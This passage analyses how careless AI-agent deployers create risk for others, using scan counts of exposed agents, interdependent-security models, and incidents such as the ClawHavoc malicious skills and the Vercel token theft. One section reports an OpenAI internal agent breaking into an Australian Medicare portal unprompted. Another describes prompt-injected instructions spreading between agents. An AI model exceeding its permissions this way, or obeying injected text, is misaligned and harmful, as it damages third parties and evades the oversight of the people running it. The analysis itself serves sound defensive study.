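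The share of the risk that comes from the least careful deployers depends heavily on how many careful ones there are. The next table gives the expected number of incidents a year in three populations of deployers with the same two levels of risk.

| Careful deployers (0.01%) | Careless deployers (5%) | Expected incidents | If the careful halve their risk | If the careless halve their risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
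| 990 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 99,990 | 10 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| 99,000 | 1,000 | 59.9 | 55.0 | 34.9 |

In the second population the careful majority causes 95% of the expected incidents, even though each of its members is as careful as before. The two groups contribute equally when there are 500 careful deployers for every careless one. In the third population the careless are again 1% of the total and cause most of the expected incidents. Growth therefore shifts the risk towards careful deployers only if the careless become a smaller share of the total.

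The best place to act first may not be where most of the risk lies. In all three populations, halving one careless deployer's risk prevents 500 times as many incidents as halving one careful deployer's. If the cost per deployer is similar, the ten careless deployers should therefore come first, even among 100,000. But in the second population, helping them would remove at most 5% of the incidents. Reducing the rest would require a measure that reaches the careful majority at very low cost per deployer.

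The benefit of extra care also depends on whether each incident adds new harm. Each stolen account adds to the loss, so halving the number of thefts roughly halves the loss. A secret design does its damage the first time thieves publish it online, so the harm depends on whether there is at least one incident. In the second population, the chance of that is above 99.99%, and it would still be 99.6% if every careful deployer halved its risk. If all 100,000 deployers could open the design, extra care by any of them would do little to keep it secret, and giving fewer of them access would make more sense.

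Incidents also differ in size. If one of the 990 careful deployers could do a thousand times as much damage as anyone else, its 0.01% risk would add as much expected harm as two careless deployers with 5% risks. The marginal test therefore uses expected harm rather than just the chance of an incident.

### How many agents strangers can reach

The split between careful and careless deployers in these examples is invented. The closest thing to a measurement comes from companies that scan the internet for software that strangers can reach. OpenClaw, the program in the gym case, has a control panel, which is a web page where the user gives the agent instructions. Outsiders can't open the panel if it responds only to the user's own computer, but some deployers put it on the public internet, where scanners can find it.

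The scanning company Censys counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier (*OpenClaw in the Wild*, 2026). Cruz observed more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February (*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*). SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found 40,214 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*), and its count soon passed 135,000 (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*). A blogger who queried Censys's data on 31 March found 63,070 and published the exact query (CyberDesserts, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). The most recent figure is from July, when Censys found more than 54,000 exposed control panels, as Sabin reported in October (*Companies are building with AI — and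 exposing new security risks*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who scanned | Exposed OpenClaw installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | over 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 |
| February, later count | SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys data, in CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
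| July | Censys, in Sabin | over 54,000 |

The program spread very quickly in those weeks, which explains some of the differences between the counts. The scanners also counted different things. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations were at only 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been almost a third lower. Cruz's total covers nearly two weeks and could include machines that were online for only one day, whereas Censys's January and March figures each cover a single date. Censys also used different search methods in the two months. The January search looked for web pages titled with the program's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and could have missed pages that already carried the new one. The March search recognised the program by how it responded, but covered only four of the numbered ports through which a computer accepts connections.

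CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys's count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. The two companies identify the program in similar ways but run separate scans, so part of the gap may come from the change of scanner. Censys's figures nearly tripled between January and March, then fell by at most 14% by July. The evidence supports a modest decline since the spring reasonably well, but not a halving.

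Even a real fall in exposure doesn't necessarily mean deployers have become more careful. CyberDesserts points out that an operator who closes the port disappears from the count while the agent keeps all its permissions. Closing the port prevents one kind of attack, but it would not have helped the person on the gym's waitlist, because no outsider was controlling that agent.

Most of the exposed panels that Censys found in January still required a token, a kind of password, before a visitor could see or do anything. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, counted the exposed servers that required no login for two other AI programs. For Ollama, which hosts language models, the count was 1,652 of more than 5,200, or about a third. For Open WebUI, a chat interface, it was 24 of more than 12,000, or 0.2%. It seems unlikely that the people who chose Ollama were 160 times as careless,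 so the software and its default settings probably account for much of the gap.

SecurityScorecard also looked for known flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it found that 63% of the OpenClaw deployments it observed were vulnerable and that 12,812 would let an attacker run commands on the machine remotely. The second figure is 32% of 40,214, so the 63% must either include less serious weaknesses or refer to a different total. The firm also linked 549 installations, about 1.4%, to earlier breaches. That doesn't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw, and some of those breaches may have happened before it was installed.

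These deployers did not all make their choices separately. Censys found at least 30% of the January installations on Alibaba's cloud service, though it warned that its data were skewed because many operators elsewhere used a relay service that hides them from scans. In the March data, the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu hosted about half. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports SecurityScorecard's explanation that people were reusing the same insecure set-ups. If so, their failures are far from independent, and the real chance of an incident is closer to the case in which one event tests everybody.

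It is unclear how many people with exposed OpenClaw panels chose to expose them, because sources disagree about the default setting. According to SiliconANGLE, the panel accepts connections from any network unless the user restricts it, so someone who installs the program on a rented server and changes nothing is exposed. Censys says the panel responds only to the local machine by default, so a user would have to expose it deliberately.

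### Tools, updates and permissions

An agent can do only what its tools allow, and many of these tools are exposed as well. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, does not require a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026. By 6 May, Censys had found more than 21,000. It began scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from services that already existed but had not yet been found.

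Censys classed 687 services as giving control over a computer system, and about 90 tools had names such as "run_command". Another 1,056 offered direct access to databases. Censys listed the tools without trying any of them, so it cannot tell how many worked. It suspected that a server displaying what looked like a company's production passwords was a decoy for attackers, and it thought many of the other servers could be hobby projects.

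The number of services also doesn't equal the number of careless deployers, because one person's decision about a single template could account for hundreds of entries. One address hosted 177 services, and 43% of all services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. One family of 319 near-identical services carried the names of different localities.

Censys's July scan was broader, covering 44 AI-related products. Sabin reports that it found nearly 268,000 exposed systems, up from about 164,000 in October 2025. In a preview, Censys (2026) reported 294,000 addresses across 43 products, up from about 183,000. The two counts differ by about a tenth, but both grew by just over 60% in nine months.

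The most common product in that scan was n8n, which automates tasks and can connect AI agents to other software. About 77,000 of its nearly 114,000 exposed installations, or two thirds, ran versions with at least one recently announced critical flaw. This lapse was too widespread to blame on a few reckless deployers.

These scans count exposed systems but not the total number of systems, so they can't show whether the typical deployer has become more careful. A 60% rise in exposed systems would mean the typical deployer had become more careful if the number of deployers tripled, but less careful if it grew by only 20%. The scans also miss agents on private networks, which presumably include most of those inside large firms.

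Surveys can reach some of those firms. *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, the model of AI deployment discussed earlier, cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. At 79% of organisations, agents had created ways into systems that were hard to monitor, and only 22% applied their access controls consistently. These figures are self-reported, and respondents may differ in which privileges they count as necessary. The survey also covers organisations, while many OpenClaw users run it at home.

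If the survey is roughly right, though, excess permissions are the norm, and fixing only the worst few deployers would achieve little. Suppose that 740 of 1,000 deployers each have a 1% risk of an incident from excess permissions and the rest have none. Fixing ten of the 740 would remove 1.4% of the expected incidents. Fixing ten deployers removed up to 83% in this section's first example because the lapse was rare there.

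The same paper cites an IBM study in which 97% of the organisations that reported AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI. The figure has no comparison group, so it is not strong evidence that weak controls cause incidents. Organisations without incidents may lack such controls almost as often, and the Cloud Security Alliance's figures suggest that weak controls are common everywhere.

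### What exposure counts leave out

A count of exposed agents measures opportunities for harm. Estimating expected harm also requires knowing how likely someone is to exploit each opportunity, how large the loss would be, and who would suffer it. The scans don't measure any of these. Sabin notes that Censys's findings don't establish whether the systems are vulnerable to attack, and even a system proven vulnerable may never cause a loss.

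Exposed agents vary enormously in what an intruder could take from them. One may run on a spare computer with no accounts attached, while another can read the email of a company's finance department. CyberDesserts found database programs on thousands of the machines that ran OpenClaw in March, but could not say whether the databases held live data or were empty test copies. Censys similarly says the danger from MCP may lie in one server, among thousands of hobby projects, that an employee of a large organisation set up without understanding the risk. If losses are that uneven, expected harm could stay almost unchanged after a fall in the count from 135,000 to 54,000, but drop sharply after a fix to one machine.

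The counts also mix harm to owners with harm to other people, and they treat every machine the same however much its owner could lose. An intruder on a single home computer might delete the owner's files or find an employer's passwords. Censys says that for many hobby servers, the effect may be limited to the machine joining a future botnet, a group of hijacked computers that attackers control together. That effect is limited only for the owner, because the botnet's victims are other people, as in Varian's virus example.

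### A lapse at a leading developer

In the Australian government's best-known AI incident of 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into a government website. The incident did not involve hobbyists or exposed control panels. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

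OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) carries a report that dates the break-in to 18 July, but the parliamentary documents date it a month earlier, and Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) also gives June.

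Xinhua quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Marles told reporters that the information had not been particularly well protected, but the government was worried that the agent had bypassed the protection without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The company named four agencies, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, had already drawn attention in July to another case, in which OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face, a platform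 where researchers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

The marginal test has a clear result for the Medicare portal. OpenAI would almost certainly have prevented the break-in by limiting the agent to an approved list of websites. More care from any other deployer would have made no difference. Services Australia, which runs the portal, could also have prevented the break-in by repairing the flaw, much as the gym could have repaired its booking software. For this harm, OpenAI was the least careful deployer, even though few organisations have more expertise in supervising agents.

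That does not fit well with the models in the previous section, in which the party that takes least care is the one for whom care costs most or safety is worth least. Supervision presumably costs OpenAI less than it costs a hobbyist. A likelier explanation for its lack of care is that the loss would fall on somebody else. Developers also have reasons to run agents with fewer safeguards during training and testing, so one company can be careful with its public products and careless with its internal ones. Care depends on the activity as much as on the deployer, and ranking whole organisations from careful to careless can hide this.

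Careful deployment includes noticing what has gone wrong, and here the delays were long. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing past activity. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. For almost three months, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

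The review that uncovered the incident covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At that scale, even a low failure rate produces incidents. If each run had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a break-in, two billion runs would produce two break-ins on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. A hobbyist whose agent was a thousand times as likely to cause a break-in on each run, and who made a thousand runs a year, would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one that year. It would take 2,000 such hobbyists to match the developer's expected number of break-ins.

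## How a lapse at one deployer reaches others

OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal directly. A lapse can also spread in stages, when an intruder gets into one deployer's systems and uses what is there to reach the next deployer. A firm that supervises its own agents well may therefore lose data through a partner that does not. Economists call this interdependent security. It makes firms less willing to invest in security, because a firm that pays for protection still bears the risk that comes from others.

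Kunreuther and Heal (2002) developed the model in *Interdependent Security* with airline baggage in mind. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. In their sequel of the same main title, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) recount that terrorists had checked in the bag containing the bomb with Malta Airlines, whose security was minimal, and that the bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London. Staff at both airports assumed that someone had inspected it in Malta. Pan Am would not have found this bag however thoroughly it screened the bags it checked in itself.

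### Two parties

Suppose two firms run AI agents that exchange data. A firm without protection has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* through its own lapse, and a probability *q* of passing the same loss to the other firm. Protection costs *c* and removes both risks, but it doesn't stop losses passed on by the other firm. Each firm can suffer the loss only once.

If the other firm protects itself, protection saves a firm *pL* and is worth buying at any cost below that. If the other firm does not, an unprotected firm expects to lose *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, because a loss from outside matters only if the firm hasn't already caused its own. A protected firm expects to lose *qL*, so protection saves *pL*(1 − *q*). The saving is smaller because, with probability *q*, the loss a firm avoids causing itself arrives through the other firm anyway.

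In Kunreuther and Heal's example, *p* is 10%, *q* is 20%, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 95. The table gives one firm's expected cost, including what it pays for protection.

| | The other firm protects | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 95 | 295 |
| Do not protect | 100 | 280 |

The firm should pay for protection if its partner does, and not otherwise. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both firms to protect themselves and also for neither to, but each firm's costs are almost three times as high if neither does.

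Two equilibria exist only when protection costs between 80 and 100. Below 80, each firm protects itself whatever the other does. Above 100, neither does, even though both would be better off if both did at any cost below 280. At a cost of 150, joint protection would save each firm 130, but either could save another 50 by dropping its protection while the other kept its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to protect would not solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise. At a cost of 95, a promise would work if the other firm believed it.

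Likewise, on the island of Anarchia, a high dike is worth building only if the neighbours build high ones too. But an islander who builds alone gets no benefit, while a firm that is the only one to protect itself still saves 80.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can suffer the loss only once. Heal and Kunreuther (2002), in *You Can Only Die Once*, contrast baggage with acid rain, where one country's pollution adds to another's. When losses add up like this, protection saves *pL* whatever the other party does. The 2004 paper covers the cases in between with a number, here called *a*, that runs from 0 if losses add up fully to 1 if a second loss does no further harm. Protection is then worth *pL*(1 − *aq*) when the partner is unprotected. In the example, this equals 95 when *a* is 0.25, so the bad equilibrium disappears when *a* is lower than that. In the earlier examples,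 *a* would be close to 1 for a secret design that thieves publish online and close to 0 for thefts from separate accounts. When losses add up, a firm still ignores the harm it passes on to others, but their failure to protect themselves no longer discourages it from protecting itself.

What the protection covers also matters. El Al, Israel's national airline, screened bags that arrived from other airlines as well as its own. In the two-firm example, protection that blocked both kinds of risk would be worth 280 beside a careless partner and only 100 beside a careful one, so neglect by others would make protection more attractive. A deployer that checks everything its agent receives has this kind of protection, while one that only limits its own agent's permissions may not.

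### Many parties

With more than two parties, the risk each one faces from the others depends on whether the same harm can strike more than once. A bomb destroys only one plane. If *n* airlines exchange bags and none of them screens, each airline's dangerous bags are spread over *n* − 1 others, so it has probability *q*/(*n* − 1) of passing one to any particular airline. The chance that a given airline receives none is [1 − *q*/(*n* − 1)]^(*n*−1), which approaches e^(−*q*) as *n* grows. A computer virus can infect every machine it reaches, so each unprotected machine has the full probability *q* of infecting any other. The chance that a given machine avoids infection by all the others is (1 − *q*)^(*n*−1), which approaches zero as *n* grows.

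Multiplying these chances by *pL* gives the most a party would pay to protect itself when nobody else does. The table uses the same numbers as before.

| Parties | Airline baggage | Computer network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 81.0 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 1.4 |
| Limit | 81.9 | 0 |

In a large network of unprotected machines, an owner who buys protection will almost certainly suffer the loss anyway, so protection is worth almost nothing.

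An airline's incentive never falls that far. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, write that the benefit of screening approaches 63% of its full value when airlines are very likely to transfer bags, but their formula gives 37%. At *q* = 1, the other airlines cause an expected loss of 63% of *L*, which leaves a benefit of e^(−1), or 37%, of the full value.

Most harms that pass between AI agents resemble the virus more than the bomb, because a thief can copy a password or a file without using it up. But the value of protection falls to zero only if every party can also reach every other with the same probability, and most deployers have no contact with one another. Kunreuther and Heal's example of fire in an apartment building is closer. A fire can spread only to the *m* units nearby, so a sprinkler is worth *pL*(1 − *q*)^*m* however tall the building is. With the numbers above,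 protection would be worth 33 to a firm whose agents exchange data with five careless partners, regardless of the total number of deployers.

### Tipping

When parties differ in how much danger they pose, a change by one of them can lead all the others to make the same change. Economists call this tipping. Heal and Kunreuther illustrate it with three airlines, where a bombing causes a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys their own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to each of the others. For airline 3, these chances are 20% and 30%. Screening costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

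If nobody screens, airline 1 escapes bombs from the other two with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Screening is therefore worth 63 to airline 1, less than its cost of 85, and the same is true for airline 2. Airline 3 would gain 162 from screening but pay 200, so nobody screens. If a regulator then requires airline 3 to screen, screening becomes worth 90 to airlines 1 and 2, so they screen too. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3.

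Airlines 1 and 2 could also pay airline 3 to screen first. Airline 3 would lose 38 by screening alone, so a payment of 38 would persuade it even if it expected nobody to follow. The other two would each gain 348 before subtracting the payment. The airlines may also start screening one after another. If airline 2's screening cost were 95, airline 3's decision would at first lead only airline 1 to screen. Airline 2 would then face no danger from others, so screening would be worth 100 to it and it would follow.

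A critical coalition is a group whose decision to protect makes everyone else want to protect too. Heal and Kunreuther argue that the smallest such group consists of the parties that endanger others most, provided each party poses about the same danger to all the others. They also prove that no such group exists if losses add up, because protection by some parties then doesn't change the others' incentives.

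They conclude that this smallest group is also the cheapest to persuade, but that is not always true. Suppose screening costs the three airlines 68, 68 and 175. No airline screens at first, but if any one started, the other two would follow. Persuading airline 3 would cost 13, but persuading airline 1 would cost only 5. A regulator choosing where to start should therefore consider how close each party already is to protecting itself, as well as how much danger it poses.

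Tipping is much harder when the parties are alike. Suppose 1,000 identical deployers share a network, *q* is 1%, and protection again costs 95 and saves 100 when everyone else is protected. A deployer will then protect itself only if at most five others are unprotected. A regulator would have to get 994 deployers to protect themselves before the last six would do so voluntarily. Tipping is therefore most useful where most of the spread comes from a few parties, such as firms whose agents hold credentials for hundreds of customers' systems.

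### Stolen credentials and trusted accounts

In the models, *q* is a single number, but for AI agents it stands for a series of events that differs by channel.

An agent needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to use email, databases and other services. If an intruder copies a credential from a careless deployer, the service will usually treat the intruder as the credential's owner. The theft does less damage if the credential gives access only to what the task requires, expires quickly, or is revoked as soon as someone notices the theft.

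In about February 2026, according to Trend Micro, the Lumma Stealer malware infected Context.ai, a small company that makes an AI office suite. Attackers obtained the company's access tokens for Google Workspace, Google's office service for organisations. These tokens let one application use a person's account in another without the password. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, had used the suite with a work account. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Vercel as saying that the compromise might have affected hundreds of the tool's users in many organisations.

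The attackers then used one victim's account against the victim's employer, Vercel. SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026) reports, citing Vercel's bulletin, that they took over the employee's Google identity. From there they got into internal systems, where they could read some customers' environment variables. These are settings stored outside a program's code, often including passwords for other services. The attackers could read the ones that nobody had marked as sensitive. Field Effect's *Vercel confirms supply-chain breach linked to third-party AI tool* (2026) notes that they relied on valid permissions and did not exploit a flaw in Vercel's platform.

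The case is relevant to AI agents because people connect them to their work accounts with the same kind of token, although the published accounts of the case don't describe an agent misbehaving. It also shows why a compromised account is more dangerous to a partner than a stranger is, because the partner already trusts the account and the attacker can do whatever its real owner could. If a supplier's agent normally sends invoices to a customer's agent, for instance, a thief who controls the supplier's account could send one with new bank details. The customer could prevent the loss by confirming such changes through a different channel, or by limiting what its agent may pay without a person's approval.

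### Malicious add-ons

Deployers can extend an agent with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that anyone can publish in an online registry. A criminal can publish a malicious skill there, and deployers who install it give it their agent's access. The registry's operator can stop the attack by checking skills before publication, and a deployer can stop it by not installing the skill or by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach.

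In early 2026, attackers filled ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw, with malicious skills in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how they gave these skills names similar to popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings so that they appeared first. The skills collected access keys, saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a short description file and an account more than a week old.

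Koi Security initially found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Bitdefender's wider scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%, and that later reports put the total at 1,184. Wider searching probably explains part of the increase. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces the 1,184 to just twelve accounts, with 677 from one account, whereas *ASTELD* attributes 354 to the most prolific attacker.

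These figures show the number of skills but not how many deployers installed them. At least some did, since *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that a security firm detected traces of malicious code having run on affected machines.

Automatic checks catch only part of the problem. The same guide cites a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and all three agreed on just 0.69%. This could mean that each scanner misses most of what the others find, or that many of the warnings are false, and there is evidence for both. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that manual checks of the 620 skills its detector flagged in seven registries confirmed 400 and rejected the rest. But 262 of the confirmed skills were previously undisclosed and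 came from three registries that already had security checks.

### Poisoned content

An agent reads web pages, emails and messages, and its language model may treat instructions in that text as if they came from the agent's deployer. An attacker can therefore affect an agent without stealing anything, by writing text that the agent will read. The harm spreads if the agent repeats the text in a shared document or sends it to other agents. It stops at an agent that ignores the instructions or lacks the permissions to carry them out.

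Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, showed in a laboratory that an attack can spread by itself from one agent to another, and that running agents in a sandbox stops it. But almost none of the public configurations they examined used a sandbox.

Whether such an attack dies out depends on how many new agents each affected agent brings in. Suppose each one's messages reach 20 others, and 4% of those act on the instructions and pass them on. Each affected agent then adds 0.8 more on average, and the attack ends after affecting about five agents in total. At 6%, each adds 1.2, and the attack can keep growing until it runs out of new agents. A small change in how careful ordinary deployers are could therefore determine whether an attack dies out or keeps growing, even if the most careless deployers didn't change.

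### Two models of AI deployment

Firms also decide how widely to use AI in the first place, and Sukwoong Choi's *The Security Cost of Intelligence* adds this choice to the problem. A firm chooses its level of deployment, α, and its security spending, *d*. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − λθα²/(α + *d*) − *d*

where θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how well prepared the organisation is to use it, and λ is how severe a breach would be. The third term is the expected loss from breaches. It combines the share of the added exposure left undefended, α/(α + *d*), with the damage, λθα.

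When λθ is above 1, the firm spends √(λθ) − 1 on security for each unit of deployment and sets deployment at α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). More capable AI can therefore lead a firm to deploy less. For example, if λ and μ are both 2, doubling θ from 1 to 2 reduces deployment from 1.17 to 1.00.

The firm in this model ignores losses to outsiders, which are again *e* dollars for each dollar the firm itself loses. The social optimum is what a firm would choose if its λ were 1 + *e* times as large. In one of Choi's examples, a financial company with θ and μ at 2, λ at 1.25 and *e* at 1 would choose a deployment of 1.84 and spend 0.58 per unit on security. The social optimum is a deployment of 0.53 with security spending of 1.24 per unit. A regulator who could limit deployment but not control security spending would allow only 0.26, because each unit would be less well defended than at the social optimum.

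In the model, better AI can reduce deployment only if firms give more capable systems wider access. Excessive deployment doesn't require that assumption, only a loss to outsiders, *e*, that the firm ignores. But *e* is a fixed number, and the outsiders make no decisions. The model therefore gives a reason to expect too much deployment with too little protection, but it doesn't show how a breach spreads or what a careful partner could do about it.

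*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes a theorem on underinvestment in which a compromise at one financial institution can spread to others along a network of links. Each link multiplies the risk by a number *t*, so two links multiply it by *t*². Each institution chooses its level of prevention, and the cost rises with the square of that level.

An institution acting alone sets its prevention in proportion to the risk it creates for itself, including any that spreads to others and comes back. The socially optimal level is proportional to all the risk it creates, including the risk to others. Suppose a compromise at one bank can spread to ten others with *t* at 0.1, and nothing comes back. The bank counts only its own 1 unit of risk, but the total risk, including the risk to the others, is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so it chooses half the optimal level of prevention.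 The ten others endanger only themselves, so they choose the optimal level. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring every firm to meet the social optimum reduced expected harm by 39%, though the simulation used illustrative numbers.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that tipping cannot help here, because there is no better equilibrium to move to. Each institution's best choice is the same whatever the others do. This follows from their assumption that risks from different sources add up, and Heal and Kunreuther likewise found tipping impossible when losses are additive. The theorem also assumes that prevention reduces only the compromises that start at an institution, not those that pass through it. An institution that could block the latter would have more reason to do so when its neighbours were careless.

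The two approaches give nearly the same answer when contagion is unlikely. If *q* were 1% in the two-firm example, both equilibria would exist only for costs between 99 and 100, so coordination would rarely matter. The main problem would be that each firm ignores the harm it does to the other. With many partners or a high chance of contagion, this range of costs widens, and an agreement or a first mover can achieve more.

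### When one lapse is enough

Shared credentials, like the confidential file that three firms' agents could open, come closest to following the weakest-link rule. If a database accepts the same key from anyone, a thief only needs to copy it from the least careful firm that holds it. The other firms' care still matters if thieves try each firm separately.

The Vercel breach required several failures in a row. Context.ai had to lose its tokens, a Vercel employee had to have connected the tool to a work account, that account had to give access to internal systems, and customers' secrets had to be stored in variables not marked sensitive. If four such conditions each held half the time, independently, an attack would succeed about 6% of the time. Reducing any one of them to 5% would cut that to about 0.6%. On a single route, one strong barrier can therefore stop most attacks, much as under best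 shot. The weakest-link rule applies to the choice between routes, because an attacker needs only one that is open from end to end.

Poisoned content and malicious add-ons harm another deployer only if that deployer also fails, either because its agent acts on the text or because it installs the add-on. Careful deployers can therefore largely protect themselves, however many careless ones there are. Misuse of a partner's account similarly requires the partner to accept a request without checking it.

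Harm to the people who install a malicious skill can still spread to others. The ClawHavoc skills stole access keys, and a stolen key may open a system that many people share. If someone who installed one of the skills holds the key to a customer database, everyone whose data is in it is exposed.

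## Harms that depend on the care of all deployers together

Unlike the theft of a shared key, some harms build up from contributions that are individually too small to matter, such as needless requests to a public website. No single deployer causes such a harm or could prevent it alone. A simple model is

*H* = *g*(Σ *a*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ))

where *a*ᵢ is the volume of activity of deployer *i*'s agent, for example in requests a day. Care, *x*ᵢ, now runs from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of the resulting burden that the deployer removes. An agent that makes 200 requests a day with *x* at 0.5 therefore adds 100 to the sum. The function *g* turns the sum into harm, *H*, measured in dollars or hours of delay. If *g* is a straight line, each request removed reduces harm by the same amount, however many others remain.

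### A $5 precaution that saves one cent

Suppose 10,000 equally active deployers take no care and together cause $1,000,000 of harm a year, which they bear equally. If one of them took full care, the harm would fall by $100, but that deployer would save only one cent because it bears a ten-thousandth of the harm. It will therefore turn down a precaution that costs $5. The others reason the same way, so each loses $100 a year that they could have prevented by all spending $5.

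Trust among deployers doesn't solve this problem, because the precaution saves a deployer one cent whatever the others do. One deployer also can't supply all the effort, as one party does in Varian's total-effort equilibrium. Even if it reduces its own agent's requests to zero, it can't reduce the requests of other deployers' agents.

More generally, a deployer that causes a share *s* of the total harm *H* and bears the same share of it saves *s*²*H* by taking full care. If 447 or fewer equal deployers caused the same $1,000,000 of harm, each would save at least $5 and would buy the precaution.

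### Reports and code sent to volunteers

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it. The maintainers who check these proposals are often volunteers. An AI agent can write a bug report in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to find out whether it is true.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. They stopped in early 2026 after a surge of poor submissions, when fewer than 5% of reports turned out to describe real vulnerabilities, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*

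Liu and colleagues also examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They identified 3,000 that involved AI, sent from 2,316 accounts, so at least 70% of those accounts sent these projects only one such report. Unless a few people ran many accounts, blocking the most frequent senders would have removed little of the total. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

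In most of these reports (2,508), a person had found the bug and used AI to diagnose or describe it. AI had found the bug in 396, and maintainers suspected AI use in the other 96. The 396 are closest to the work of AI agents, though some may come from people who pasted code into a chatbot. Their number rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

The same data give little support to the idea that AI is flooding every project with false reports. The total number of reports stayed roughly stable, and among reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in validity between those with and without AI involvement. However, maintainers had reached no clear verdict on 62% of the bugs AI found. The sample also left out projects with more than 4,000 issues over the period, and it covers public reports, while curl's trouble was with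 security reports, which people usually send privately.

Careful checking by the sender can make reports much more reliable. Reports were more likely to be valid if AI had helped to reproduce the failure, but not if it had helped with the writing. Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, after checking the AI's claims and making sure that others could reproduce the failures. Maintainers confirmed 70% of these reports, compared with 26% in the main dataset. The researchers were probably more skilled than the average sender, so the same checks may achieve less for others.

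Better reports can still mean more work. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem by April, and that 15–16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. If a project goes from 100 reports with 5 real vulnerabilities to 200 reports with 32, the number of reports that don't describe real vulnerabilities rises from 95 to 168. Many of those now identify ordinary bugs, but somebody still has to read them. In May, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times that of 2024, and described the backlog as a mental strain.

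In the model, both *x* and *a* have risen. The formula also leaves out a benefit of valid reports, which is that they let the maintainers repair flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release that would fix 22 flaws. More care by the senders would do little to reduce the load from valid reports. Stenberg asked for money to pay more developers.

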